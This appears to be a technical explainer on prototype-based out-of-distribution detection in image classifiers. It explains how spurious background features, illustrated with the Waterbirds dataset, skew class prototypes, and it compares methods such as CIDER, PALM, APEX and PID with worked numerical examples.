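# Spurious features and robustness in prototype-based out-of-distribution detection

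## Out-of-distribution detection, prototypes and spurious features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of a machine-learning model's classes, so that the model can decline to classify them. Take a model that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, with a detector attached to turn away anything else. Somebody gives it a photograph of a lake with no bird in it. The detector ought to reject the picture. But nearly every waterbird in the training photographs had water behind it, so the lake scores as familiar, the detector accepts it, and the model files it under waterbirds. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave bird-free scenes to classifiers of this sort, which labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds. (That figure counts the classifier's labels.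 How many of the scenes a detector would let through is a separate measurement.)

An ordinary classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on, and it usually outputs probabilities that add up to one across them. A classifier trained on waterbirds and landbirds therefore divides the probability between those two classes even when it is shown a boat or a blank wall, and it sometimes assigns one of them great confidence. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point to healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where overconfident answers on unfamiliar data could do serious harm. A detector separates in-distribution (ID) inputs, which belong to the known classes, from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which do not, so the system can pass rejected inputs to a person or fall back on a cautious default.

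One common design stores a typical point for each known class, called a prototype, and rejects inputs that lie far from all the prototypes. If the prototype for "waterbird" partly encodes water, an image of a lake with no bird may lie close enough to be accepted.

### Scores, thresholds and measures of quality

Detectors generally compute a single score S(x) for each input x, which should be high when the input resembles the ID training data and low otherwise. Ming and colleagues write the decision rule as "in" if S(x) ≥ λ and "out" if S(x) < λ, where λ is a chosen threshold. People typically set λ so that a high fraction of ID data passes, for instance 95%. This requires only ID examples, which is convenient because nobody can collect a fair sample of every input a model might receive.

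Two measures of a detector's quality recur throughout this field, and a small invented case is enough to work both out by hand. Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten photographs:

| Photograph | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on a lake | known | 95 |
| Waterbird at sea | known | 90 |
| Empty lake | unknown | 88 |
| Landbird in a broadleaf forest | known | 85 |
| Landbird in a bamboo forest | known | 80 |
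| Empty ocean | unknown | 60 |
| Empty forest | unknown | 50 |
| Waterbird in a bamboo forest | known | 40 |
| Cat indoors | unknown | 20 |
| House number | unknown | 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold is relaxed. Five known and five unknown photographs make 25 pairs. The two top-scoring waterbirds each score higher than all five unknowns, the two landbirds each score higher than four (all but the empty lake), and the waterbird in the bamboo forest scores higher than only the cat and the house number. The known photograph therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 80%. A detector that scored at random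 would get 50%, and a figure below 50% means that unknown inputs tend to be scored as more familiar than known ones.

FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five known photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, which requires lowering the threshold to 40. The detector then also accepts three of the five unknowns (the empty lake, ocean and forest), so FPR@95 is 60%.

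FPR@95 depends heavily on the least familiar ID inputs. If the waterbird in the bamboo forest had scored 84 instead of 40, the threshold could have stayed at 80 and FPR@95 would have been 20%, while AUROC would have risen only from 80% to 88%. A detector can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other, often because of a handful of known objects in unusual surroundings.

### From a photograph to a prototype

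A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Comparing two grids directly is close to useless, because shifting a gull slightly to the left changes many of the numbers. Prototype-based detectors instead compare condensed descriptions produced by a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings have been tuned on many example images. The network, called the backbone, turns each grid into a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the embedding. If the tuning went well, photographs with similar content have similar embeddings.

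The backbone does not have to be built for bird images. Zohrabi and colleagues mostly use ResNet-50, a widely used pretrained image network, without training it further. No one assigns meanings to the individual numbers in an embedding, so there is generally no single "water" entry that an engineer could find and delete. This is a large part of why the problem is hard.

An embedding gives each photograph a set of coordinates, so we can measure the distance between two photographs. If embeddings had only two numbers, three waterbird photographs might land at (2, 9), (3, 8) and (4, 10). Averaging each coordinate gives a class mean of (3, 9), which the simplest detectors use as the prototype. A new photograph at (3, 7) is 2 units from the prototype. One at (9, 1) is 10 units away, so it looks much less like a waterbird to the detector. Detectors differ in how they turn distances into scores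 and in how many prototypes they keep per class, but averaging is the basic step in all the versions relevant to the lake example. The average keeps whatever the photographs of a class have in common, which can include the shoreline as well as the birds' webbed feet.

### Core and spurious features

Ming and colleagues gave the problem its formal shape. In their model two ingredients generate every input:

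x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

The invariant features z_inv are the cues a viewer needs to recognise the class, such as the shape of a beak or claw, and they depend on the label y. The environmental features z_e depend on the picture's environment e, such as a lake or a forest. The function τ turns both into pixels. Zohrabi and colleagues call these core features and spurious features, and distinguish them causally. A core feature has a causal relation to the label, whereas a spurious feature is only correlated with the label in the training data.

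The network receives pixels, and neither it nor the detector is given z_inv and z_e separately. The split exists only in the analyst's description, and it depends on what the analyst decides the class is about. The environment need not be a place. In a second test, Ming and colleagues used portraits of celebrities, with grey hair and other hair as the classes and gender as the environment, because 82.9% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. For a model trained to recognise men, gender would instead define the class and hair colour would be the environment.

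### The Waterbirds dataset

The standard place to study all this is a dataset in which the experimenters control the surroundings. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds out of two existing collections. One, known as CUB, holds photographs of birds with a species label and a pixel-level outline of each bird. The other, Places, holds photographs of scenes. The construction runs as follows:

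- Seabirds (albatrosses, cormorants, gulls, pelicans, puffins and so on) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes, mergansers and a few others) get the label "waterbird". Every other species gets the label "landbird".
- The outline serves to cut each bird out of its original photograph.
- The bird goes onto a new background, which is either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest).
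- In the training set, 95% of waterbirds go onto water and 95% of landbirds onto land. The remaining 5% of each class get the opposite background.

The label depends only on the bird's species, so a gull pasted onto a bamboo forest background is still labeled a waterbird.

Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, which Ming and colleagues write as pairs g = (y, e). *Just Train Twice*, a paper on making classifiers reliable for every group, sorts them in the now usual way: *Just Train Twice* (2021) has landbirds on land and waterbirds on water as the majority groups, and landbirds on water and waterbirds on land as the minority groups. The correlation rate r measures how lopsided the split is:

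r = P(water | waterbird) = P(land | landbird)

At r = 0.5, the background carries no information about the bird. At r = 1, there are no minority groups, so nothing in the training data distinguishes "has a waterbird's body" from "has water in it". *AIM* (2025), a paper on making image classifiers easier to interpret, includes both this version and the 95% version.

Sagawa and colleagues give the total of 4,795 training images and the size of the smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024), which deals with finding such groups when nobody has labelled them, gives all four counts. Zohrabi and colleagues rebuilt the training set at r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, but the bird and background labels in their table of group sizes appear to have changed places. As printed, it has 3,687 waterbirds and 1,108 landbirds at r = 0.9, against 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds in the original. With the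 labels swapped back, the counts line up:

| Group | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 1,853 | 3,318 | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 1,853 | 369 | 184 |
| Waterbirds on water | 544 | 997 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds on land | 545 | 111 | 56 |

The correlation rate is a share within each class. Landbirds are more than three times as common as waterbirds in the original set, so this rate differs from the share of pictures with water that show a waterbird, which is 85% (1,057 of 1,241).

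*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images. The training set is imbalanced, but the validation and test sets split each class evenly between water and land backgrounds, because Sagawa and colleagues wanted enough images of the rare combinations to measure performance on them. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and half of the test images.

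Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, and Zohrabi and colleagues consider it too limited in scale and realism to be the only dataset in an evaluation. Its advantage is that an experimenter can change r while keeping nearly everything else the same, which no collection of natural photographs allows.

### Spurious and non-spurious OOD inputs

With inputs described as pairs of features, OOD inputs divide according to their surroundings. Ming and colleagues define both kinds with a label Ȳ from outside the known set:

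- A spurious OOD input is x = τ(z_Ȳ, z_e). The object is unknown but the environment is one from the training data. Their example is a boat on water.
- A non-spurious OOD input is x = τ(z_Ȳ, z_ē), where ē is an environment that the training data do not contain. Their example is a cat indoors.

Among the ten photographs above, the lake, ocean and forest are spurious OOD inputs, while the cat and the house number are non-spurious. On the non-spurious inputs alone, the invented detector has an AUROC of 100% and an FPR@95 of 0%. On the spurious ones, its AUROC is 67% (10 pairs out of 15) and its FPR@95 is 100%. The pooled AUROC of 80% and FPR@95 of 60% match neither group's results, and the detector would have had perfect scores on a benchmark made up entirely of cats and house numbers.

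Spurious OOD inputs differ from unknown objects that resemble known ones. Many earlier studies had tested detectors on classes close in meaning to the training classes. A boat, by contrast, does not resemble a duck, and it confuses a detector only because of its surroundings.

The test sets only approximate the definitions of spurious and non-spurious OOD inputs. For Waterbirds, Ming and colleagues used land and water scenes from Places as the spurious inputs, and two collections of scene photographs and one of house numbers as the non-spurious ones. They found the scene photographs harder to reject than the house numbers and attributed this to their greater similarity to the training images, so being "non-spurious" is evidently a matter of degree. The empty scenes also stand in for scenes with unfamiliar objects, such as a boat on a lake. A boat would add shapes to the image that might move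 its embedding away from the birds or, if the boat is small and white, towards them. Good results on empty water are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that a detector would also reject boats.

### Accepting the unknown and rejecting the known

A detector can fail by accepting an unknown object, as with the lake, or by rejecting a known one, as it would reject the waterbird in the bamboo forest at any threshold above 40. That bird counts as in-distribution because waterbirds and bamboo forests both occur in the training data, and only the combination is rare. For a waterbird in a car park, the environment itself is new. This is a case of covariate shift, a change in the appearance or context of inputs whose classes remain known. Ming and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from OOD detection because the goal with such an input is to classify it correctly. By their definition, a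 detector that rejects the bird in the car park has made a mistake.

The usual metrics don't show this second error well. AUROC combines both errors into one number. Of the five pairs that the invented detector got wrong, three involve the waterbird in the bamboo forest and three involve the empty lake (one pair involves both), but this can't be seen from the 80% figure. FPR@95 allows the detector to reject 5% of known inputs, regardless of which ones they are. In the original Waterbirds training set, the two minority groups together make up 240 of 4,795 images, or 5.0%. A detector whose threshold was set on images in those proportions could reject almost every bird on the wrong background and still meet its target.

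Both errors can come from the same bias. Zohrabi and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that relies on the spurious feature in a toy dataset. It gives high confidence to an OOD input that has the feature and low confidence to a minority ID input that lacks it. Adjusting the threshold only trades one error for the other. In the example of the ten photographs, a threshold of 89 is high enough to reject the photograph of the empty lake, but it also rejects three of the five bird photographs.

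## How prototype-based detectors score an input

Prototype-based detectors differ in which points they store and how they turn distances to those points into the score S(x). Any choice of points and distance implies an assumption about the shape of a class in embedding space, and most differences between detectors result from differences in that assumption.

### Distance to the nearest class mean

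Zohrabi and colleagues start from the simplest member of the family, which needs three steps:

1. Divide each training embedding h by its own length: z = h / ‖h‖. All embeddings then lie on a sphere of radius 1 and differ only in direction. (With more than three coordinates it is a hypersphere, but the geometry works the same way.)
2. Average the unit-length embeddings of each class c. The average, p_c, is the class prototype.
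3. Score a new input by its distance to the nearest prototype:

S(x) = −min_c ‖z − p_c‖

The minus sign turns a small distance into a high score. For Waterbirds, the detector stores just two points.

The first step matters because known inputs tend to have longer embeddings than unknown ones. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) explain in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that two known images can therefore be further from each other than either is from an unknown image. Dividing by length removes that effect.

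The formula treats every class as a single, roughly round cluster. If a class forms two clusters, its mean falls in the gap between them, where there may be no photographs. The formula also slightly penalizes varied classes, because the average of points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, and deeper inside when the points are more scattered. Even an input that points in exactly the same direction as the prototype is therefore some distance from it.

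### Mahalanobis distance

Embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how widely embeddings scatter around their class means in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences in directions where embeddings scatter widely and enlarges them where they scatter little. Suppose that known embeddings typically lie 3 units from their class mean along one coordinate and 1 unit along another, and that the two coordinates vary independently. A shift of 3 units along the first coordinate adds (3/3)² = 1 to the distance, while the same shift along the second adds (3/1)² = 9.

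The detector stores one mean per class and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes. It assumes that each class is a Gaussian cloud, dense in the middle and thinning outwards, and that all the clouds have the same size, shape and orientation. That is a strong assumption, but classes often have too few examples to estimate a separate matrix for each. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 coordinates, and the original Waterbirds training set has 1,113 waterbirds, too few for an invertible covariance matrix.

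### Distance to stored training samples

The k-nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) drops the means and stores the embedding of every training image. Its score is

S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training embedding. One can think of it as the limit of using more and more prototypes per class. When every training image is its own prototype, the distance to the nearest prototype is exactly the KNN distance with k = 1. A larger k prevents one odd training image from making its whole neighbourhood look familiar.

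KNN makes no assumption about the shape of a class, so a class can be curved or split into several pieces. However, it has to store more points (4,795 for Waterbirds instead of two) and needs enough training images wherever known inputs may fall. Ming, Sun and colleagues use k = 100 or k = 300 depending on the dataset, and found similar results for values from 10 to 500 on the standard benchmarks. Small groups are harder to handle. The original Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so with k = 100, at least 44 of the nearest neighbours of a new waterbird on land must come from other groups.

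### Why distance can beat softmax confidence

The obvious alternative to all of this is to use the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes one raw number per class, known as a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits l_c into probabilities:

P(c | x) = exp(l_c) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

The simplest confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. Its weakness is that it depends only on how the known classes' logits compare with one another, because the division cancels any constant added to all of them.

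Zohrabi and colleagues put the argument in terms of probability. A classifier estimates P(c | x), the probability of a class given the image. A distance-based detector in effect estimates p(x | c), how typical the image is of the class. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance this is exact, because log p(x | c) equals a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule links the two quantities:

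P(c | x) = p(x | c) / Σ_j p(x | j)

If an image becomes a million times less typical of every class, its class probabilities stay the same because the common factor cancels out. The probabilities therefore don't show how typical the image is of the classes overall, which is the most useful information for detection.

In a small numerical example of the effect, embeddings have three coordinates and unit length, with the waterbird prototype at (1, 0, 0) and the landbird prototype at (0, 1, 0). The similarity s between an embedding and a prototype is the cosine of the angle between them, which for unit-length vectors equals their dot product. The distance between them is √(2 − 2s). The logits are the similarities divided by a temperature of τ = 0.1, a common setting.

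| | Known waterbird | Unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.28, 0, 0.96) |
| Similarity to waterbird prototype | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Similarity to landbird prototype | 0.60 | 0 |
| Largest softmax probability | 88% | 94% |
| Distance to nearest prototype | 0.63 | 1.20 |

The known bird has something in common with both classes, so its logits are 8 and 6 and its confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 88%. The unknown object resembles neither class, but it resembles landbirds even less than it resembles waterbirds. Its logits are 2.8 and 0, so its confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻²·⁸) = 94%. Any distance threshold between 0.63 and 1.20 accepts the bird and rejects the object, but no confidence threshold can do this because the object has the higher confidence.

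Distance works best on inputs that are far from every prototype, but softmax confidence works best on inputs that fall between classes. For example, softmax gives an unknown object exactly halfway between the two prototypes a confidence of 50%, the lowest value possible with two classes, so a confidence threshold would catch it easily. Its distance to either prototype is only 0.77, not much more than that of the known bird.

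The measurements are accordingly mixed. Ming, Sun and colleagues report AUROCs for backbones with ordinary classification training, averaged over five collections of OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the known data (tiny photographs in 100 everyday classes), Mahalanobis distance scored 79.5% and softmax confidence 75.3%. With the ten-class CIFAR-10 as the known data, confidence did better, at 90.9% against 86.5% for distance. In the CIFAR-10 tests, distance was excellent on house numbers (97.8%) but poor on two collections of scene photographs (69.6% and 73.6%).

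A third score, energy, did better than the other two on both datasets, with 82.6% and 93.1%. Energy is the logarithm of Σ_j exp(l_j), the sum that softmax divides by, so it keeps the overall level of the logits. The result suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from avoiding the division, which a detector can do without measuring distances.

None of this protects a detector against an unknown object that actually lies close to a prototype, which happens when the prototype has encoded background features.

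### CIDER: one prototype per class on a hypersphere

The methods above use the backbone's embeddings as they are. Another line of work trains the backbone to make distances more informative. This work began with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in embedding space and pushes other images away. The earlier detectors SSD+ and KNN+ combine contrastive training with Mahalanobis distance and KNN, respectively.

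Ming, Sun and colleagues argue that contrastive training is enough for classification but leaves the classes too close together for OOD detection. In their example, a model trained on cats and dogs is shown a fox. The fox's embedding falls between the two classes and stands out only if they are far apart. Their method, CIDER, therefore shapes the embeddings with two losses, which are quantities that training is meant to reduce.

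The compactness loss pulls each image i towards the prototype μ_c(i) of its own class:

L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(z_i·μ_c(i) / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·μ_j / τ) ]

The bracket is a softmax over prototypes, so this loss mainly rewards an image for being closer to its own prototype than to the others. The dispersion loss pushes the C prototypes apart:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j / τ) ]

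Training minimises L_dis + λ·L_comp, with λ = 2 by default. Each prototype is a moving average of its class's embeddings, updated with each batch and rescaled to unit length. The formulas are based on the assumption that each class's embeddings follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction.

On CIFAR-10, CIDER's class prototypes were 87.5 degrees apart on average, compared with 75.5 degrees for the contrastive training used by SSD+ and 67.2 degrees for ordinary classification training. CIDER's average is fairly close to the maximum possible for ten classes, about 96 degrees. On CIFAR-100, CIDER's average FPR@95 was 46.9%, compared with 60.2% for KNN+ and 67.2% for SSD+.

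Training with the compactness and dispersion losses together gave an average AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 85.7% for compactness alone and 54.1% for dispersion alone, which is barely better than chance. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, however, adding the dispersion loss lowered AUROC from 79.6% to 73.4%, slightly below the 74.2% achieved by plain softmax confidence.

CIDER uses prototypes to train the backbone, but by default it scores inputs without them, using KNN distance to the training embeddings. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on CIFAR-100, with an FPR@95 of 44.4%. Tests of CIDER are therefore mostly evidence about the embedding space that prototype training produces, and less about distance to a prototype as a score.

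Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025) later took dispersion further in *Provable discriminative hyperspherical embedding for out-of-distribution detection*. Their method spreads the prototypes as far apart as possible before training begins, then draws the images towards them. This avoids the risk that training settles on a mediocre arrangement of prototypes. They report a 5.37% reduction in FPR@95 on CIFAR-100.

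### PALM: several prototypes per class

One round cluster is a poor description of a class with several typical appearances. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that CIDER left some known images with almost no similarity to their own class prototype. Their method, PALM, gives each class K prototypes, six by default, and models the class as a weighted mixture:

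p(z | c) = Σ_k w_k · Z(κ) · exp(κ p_k·z)

The weight w_k expresses how strongly the image belongs to prototype p_k, κ controls how tight the clusters are, and Z(κ) makes the probabilities add up to one. For each batch of training images, PALM performs these steps:

- It computes the weights from the similarities between images and prototypes, under the constraint that all prototypes of a class receive equal total weight. Without this constraint, one prototype could attract every image.
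- It keeps each image's five largest weights and sets the remaining one to zero.
- It moves each prototype slightly towards the weighted average of its images.
- It adjusts the backbone to reduce two losses. One resembles CIDER's compactness loss, with the mixture in place of the single prototype. The other pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes prototypes of different classes apart.

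A detector with six prototypes per class is unlikely to give waterbirds on land a prototype of their own, because of the equal-weight constraint. Each prototype receives a sixth of the class's weight, about 17%, while waterbirds on land are 5% of the waterbirds in the original training set. Even if all of them were assigned to one prototype, most of its weight would come from birds on water. This is an inference from the formula, and a test on Waterbirds might turn out differently.

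Like CIDER, PALM does not use its learned prototypes to score an input. It uses Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings from an earlier layer of the network. With this score, Lu and colleagues report an average FPR@95 of 28.0% and an AUROC of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Replacing Mahalanobis distance with KNN raised FPR@95 only to 30.2%.

### APEX and PID: adapting the number of prototypes

PALM gives every class the same number of prototypes, whether the class is varied or uniform. Two methods from 2026 let the number differ.

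In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for problems caused by using a fixed number of prototypes. When they trained PALM on CIFAR-100 themselves, 55 of the 600 prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class, in pairs such as leopard and tiger or rose and tulip. They name similar backgrounds as one cause of the overlap between bus and train. This is an example of the spurious-feature problem, although the paper is not about spurious features.

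Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes before training. It takes embeddings from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and fits mixtures of k Gaussian clouds to each class for various k. It then selects the k with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

BIC(k) = N_k · ln(n_c) − 2 ln(L_k)

Here L_k is the likelihood of the fitted mixture, N_k is its number of adjustable parameters and n_c is the number of images in the class. Adding components always improves the fit, so the N_k term penalizes the extra parameters. After training, no two prototypes coincided.

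APEX also changes the score by dividing the Mahalanobis distance to each class by 1 + α·Conf(c), where Conf(c) is high if the prototypes of class c lie close to their own images and far from other classes. An input can therefore be farther from a class with high Conf(c) and still count as in-distribution. Conf(c) does not depend on why the images are similar to their prototype, so if nearly all the birds in a class appear on water, the water could raise that class's Conf(c).

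Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, adjust the number during training instead. Their method, PID, splits a prototype in two when the images assigned to it vary more than twice as much as the average for that class. Later in training, PID deletes prototypes with a low boundary score:

B = (distance to nearest prototype of another class) / (distance to nearest prototype of the same class)

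On CIFAR-100 the total rose to 726 prototypes and then fell to 168, fewer than two per class.

The deletion rule looks risky where spurious features are present. Suppose PID had created a prototype for waterbirds on land and the embeddings strongly reflected the background. That prototype would lie close to the landbirds on land, making the numerator small, and far from the waterbirds on water, making the denominator large, so it would be among the first candidates for deletion. This follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have measured it.

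The reported results on CIFAR-100 are hard to line up, because the papers disagree about the older methods:

| Method | Average FPR@95 in its own paper | In later papers |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 46.9% | 40.9% (PALM paper), 47.0% (APEX and PID papers) |
| PALM | 28.0% | 33.4% (APEX and PID papers) |
| APEX | 29.3% | – |
| PID | 25.3% | – |

APEX improves on PALM only when compared with the later of the two figures for PALM. PID beats both figures, but its result is sensitive to the splitting factor. Its FPR@95 was 25.3% with the factor at 2.0, 36.7% at 1.9 and 38.6% at 2.1. PID did not beat even the weaker PALM figure at any of the other five values tested. The evidence that adapting the number of prototypes helps is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

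The main experiments in the CIDER, PALM, APEX and PID papers do not test spurious OOD inputs. All four papers use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a 100-class subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet as known data, and take unknown inputs from collections of house numbers, scenes, textures and similar images. The harder "near-OOD" tests use images that resemble the known data in general, without a controlled link between a class and a background. With CIFAR-100 as known data, all four papers use the same five main OOD collections, and every method had its highest error on Places365, with FPR@95 between 64% and 80%. Scene photographs are the closest these benchmarks come to an empty lake, but CIFAR-100 has classes such as "forest" and "sea", so some of those scenes may show a known class.

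### MCM: prototypes made from class names

Some detectors need no training photographs of the known classes. They use image-text models such as CLIP, in which an image network and a text network are trained together to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. The embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" can therefore serve as a prototype.

Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), a method from 2022, stores one text embedding t_c per class name. For a new image with embedding v it computes the cosine similarity to each, s_c = v·t_c / (‖v‖ ‖t_c‖), and passes the similarities through a softmax with temperature τ:

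S(x) = max_c [ exp(s_c / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ) ]

MCM assumes that photographs of a class lie closer to that class's name than to the other names, but it makes no assumption about how widely the photographs scatter.

The softmax makes the score depend on the comparison between known classes again. If the two prototypes in the numerical example had come from class names, MCM at τ = 0.1 would give the same 88% for the bird and 94% for the unknown object. Raising the temperature to 1 changes these to 55% and 57%, so the unknown object still wrongly scores higher. Waterbirds has only two class names, and the problem should shrink as the list grows. With hundreds of names, most match any given image about equally badly, so the denominator is roughly constant and the score mainly reflects the best match.

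A text prototype is not averaged from training photographs, so the 95% of waterbirds pasted onto water cannot shift it towards water. Any link between waterbirds and water would have to come from the captions and photographs used to train the image-text model. Zohrabi and colleagues note that some detectors of this kind have been tested on Waterbirds, but argue that a method that is never trained on the biased data does not face the full problem.

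### Prototype training compared with other objectives

The papers behind CIDER and its successors each compare a new method with older ones. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, had no new method to promote. They trained the same small network, ResNet-18, with four general-purpose objectives and ran each combination five times on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark suite:

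- Cross-entropy is ordinary classification training. The score comes from the softmax probabilities.
- Prototype loss trains the network to place each image nearer to its own class prototype than to the others, with a small extra pull towards that prototype.
- Triplet loss takes images in threes and trains the network to place two images of one class closer together than an image of another class. The score is the distance to the nearest training embedding.
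- Average precision (AP) loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all other images. The score again comes from softmax probabilities.

The table gives mean AUROC in per cent for near-OOD inputs, which resemble the known data, and for far-OOD inputs, which do not.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 80.5 | 83.5 / 91.2 |
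| Prototype | 87.9 / 91.3 | 80.0 / 79.9 | 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Triplet | 88.9 / 92.3 | 77.0 / 80.5 | 74.4 / 84.7 |
| AP | 88.8 / 92.3 | 79.3 / 77.7 | 82.5 / 90.5 |

Prototype training did no better overall than ordinary cross-entropy training at detecting OOD inputs. It was slightly better on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, slightly worse on CIFAR-100, and 2.8 points worse on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200. The two methods had similar classification accuracy on all three datasets.

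This looks like bad news for prototypes, but the scoring rule matters a great deal here. Genç and colleagues did not score the prototype model by its distance to the nearest prototype. They converted the squared distances D_c into probabilities first:

P(c | x) = exp(−τ D_c) / Σ_j exp(−τ D_j)

In this formula, τ multiplies the distance instead of dividing the similarity. The score was then either the largest probability or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. If an input moves away from all prototypes so that every squared distance grows by the same amount, its score doesn't change, a weakness the prototype model shared with the softmax classifier.

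Genç and colleagues also chose the weight of the extra pull by classification accuracy. The chosen weights were 0.01 and 0.001, so training did little to make the classes form the tight clusters that a distance score relies on. They describe their results as comparisons of pairs of an objective and a score. The triplet model, the only one of the four with a raw distance score, did well on CIFAR-10, but its classification accuracy dropped to 69% on CIFAR-100 and 68% on ImageNet-200, against 77% and 87% for cross-entropy. Because it confuses the known classes so often on those two datasets, it is a poor test of whether distance is a good way to detect unknown ones.

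## How a class prototype absorbs a spurious feature

Zohrabi and colleagues point out that averaging skews a class prototype towards the majority group. If we reduce each photograph to two numbers, we can use simple arithmetic to work out how far a prototype moves and when the movement matters. The model below is invented and uses no real photographs or network, although some published analyses of classifiers use similar models.

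### A model with two axes

Let the first coordinate of an embedding represent the core feature and the second the spurious feature. The core value is +a for waterbirds (class A) and −a for landbirds (class B). The spurious value is +s for a water background and −s for a land background. A fraction r of each class appears on its usual background.

| Group | Embedding | Share of its class |
|---|---|---|
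| Waterbirds on water | (a, s) | r |
| Waterbirds on land | (a, −s) | 1 − r |
| Landbirds on land | (−a, −s) | r |
| Landbirds on water | (−a, s) | 1 − r |

The average spurious value of the waterbirds is r·s + (1 − r)·(−s) = (2r − 1)s. With m = 2r − 1, the waterbird prototype is (a, ms) and the landbird prototype is (−a, −ms). Only the second coordinate of each prototype depends on r, and its magnitude is proportional to m, which rises from 0 at r = 0.5 to 1 at r = 1.

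Take a = 1, s = 1.5 and r = 0.9. Then m = 0.8, and the prototypes are (1, 1.2) and (−1, −1.2). An empty lake has the spurious value of water but no bird, so it gets a core value of 0, halfway between the classes. The distances are:

- A waterbird on water, at (1, 1.5), is 0.3 from the waterbird prototype.
- A waterbird on land, at (1, −1.5), is 2.7 from the waterbird prototype but only √(2² + 0.3²) = 2.02 from the landbird prototype. The detector therefore scores it by its distance to the wrong class.
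- The empty lake, at (0, 1.5), is √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04 from the waterbird prototype.

The distances for landbirds and an empty forest are the same by symmetry. The empty lake is about half as far from a prototype as a waterbird on land. Minority samples make up 10% of the known inputs, so a detector that accepts 95% of known inputs has to accept some of them. Its threshold must therefore be at least 2.02, which means it also accepts every empty lake, and FPR@95 is 100%.

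At r = 0.5 the prototypes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Every known bird is 1.5 from its own prototype and the lake is √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.80 from both, so any threshold between 1.5 and 1.80 separates the lake from all the known birds. The embeddings of the birds and the lake are the same in the two cases, and only the proportions of the photographs in each average differ.

The simplest detector of this family also divides each embedding by its length, a step the model leaves out. Adding that step at r = 0.9 changes the distances to 0.17 for majority birds, 0.65 for the lake and 1.12 for minority birds, so their order stays the same.

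Even balanced training data doesn't make a single prototype per class safe in general. At r = 0.5, each prototype lies between the two groups of its class, where there are no photographs. An input at (0, 0), which has neither a bird nor a recognisable background, is only 1 unit from both prototypes, so it looks more familiar than any real bird.

### When the order goes wrong

The general conditions follow from four squared distances:

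- Majority sample to its own prototype: s²(1 − m)²
- Spurious OOD input to the nearest prototype: a² + s²(1 − m)²
- Minority sample to its own prototype: s²(1 + m)²
- Minority sample to the other prototype: 4a² + s²(1 − m)²

A majority sample is always closer than the OOD input, by a² in squared distance. A minority sample looks less familiar than the OOD input if both of its distances are larger than the OOD input's. Its distance to the other prototype always is, by 3a². Its distance to its own prototype is larger if s²(1 + m)² − s²(1 − m)² > a². The left side simplifies to 4ms², so the detector ranks the OOD input above the minority sample whenever

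4ms² > a²

A nearest-prototype classifier goes further and gives the minority sample the wrong label when its own prototype is the more distant of the two. That requires 4ms² > 4a², or

ms² > a²

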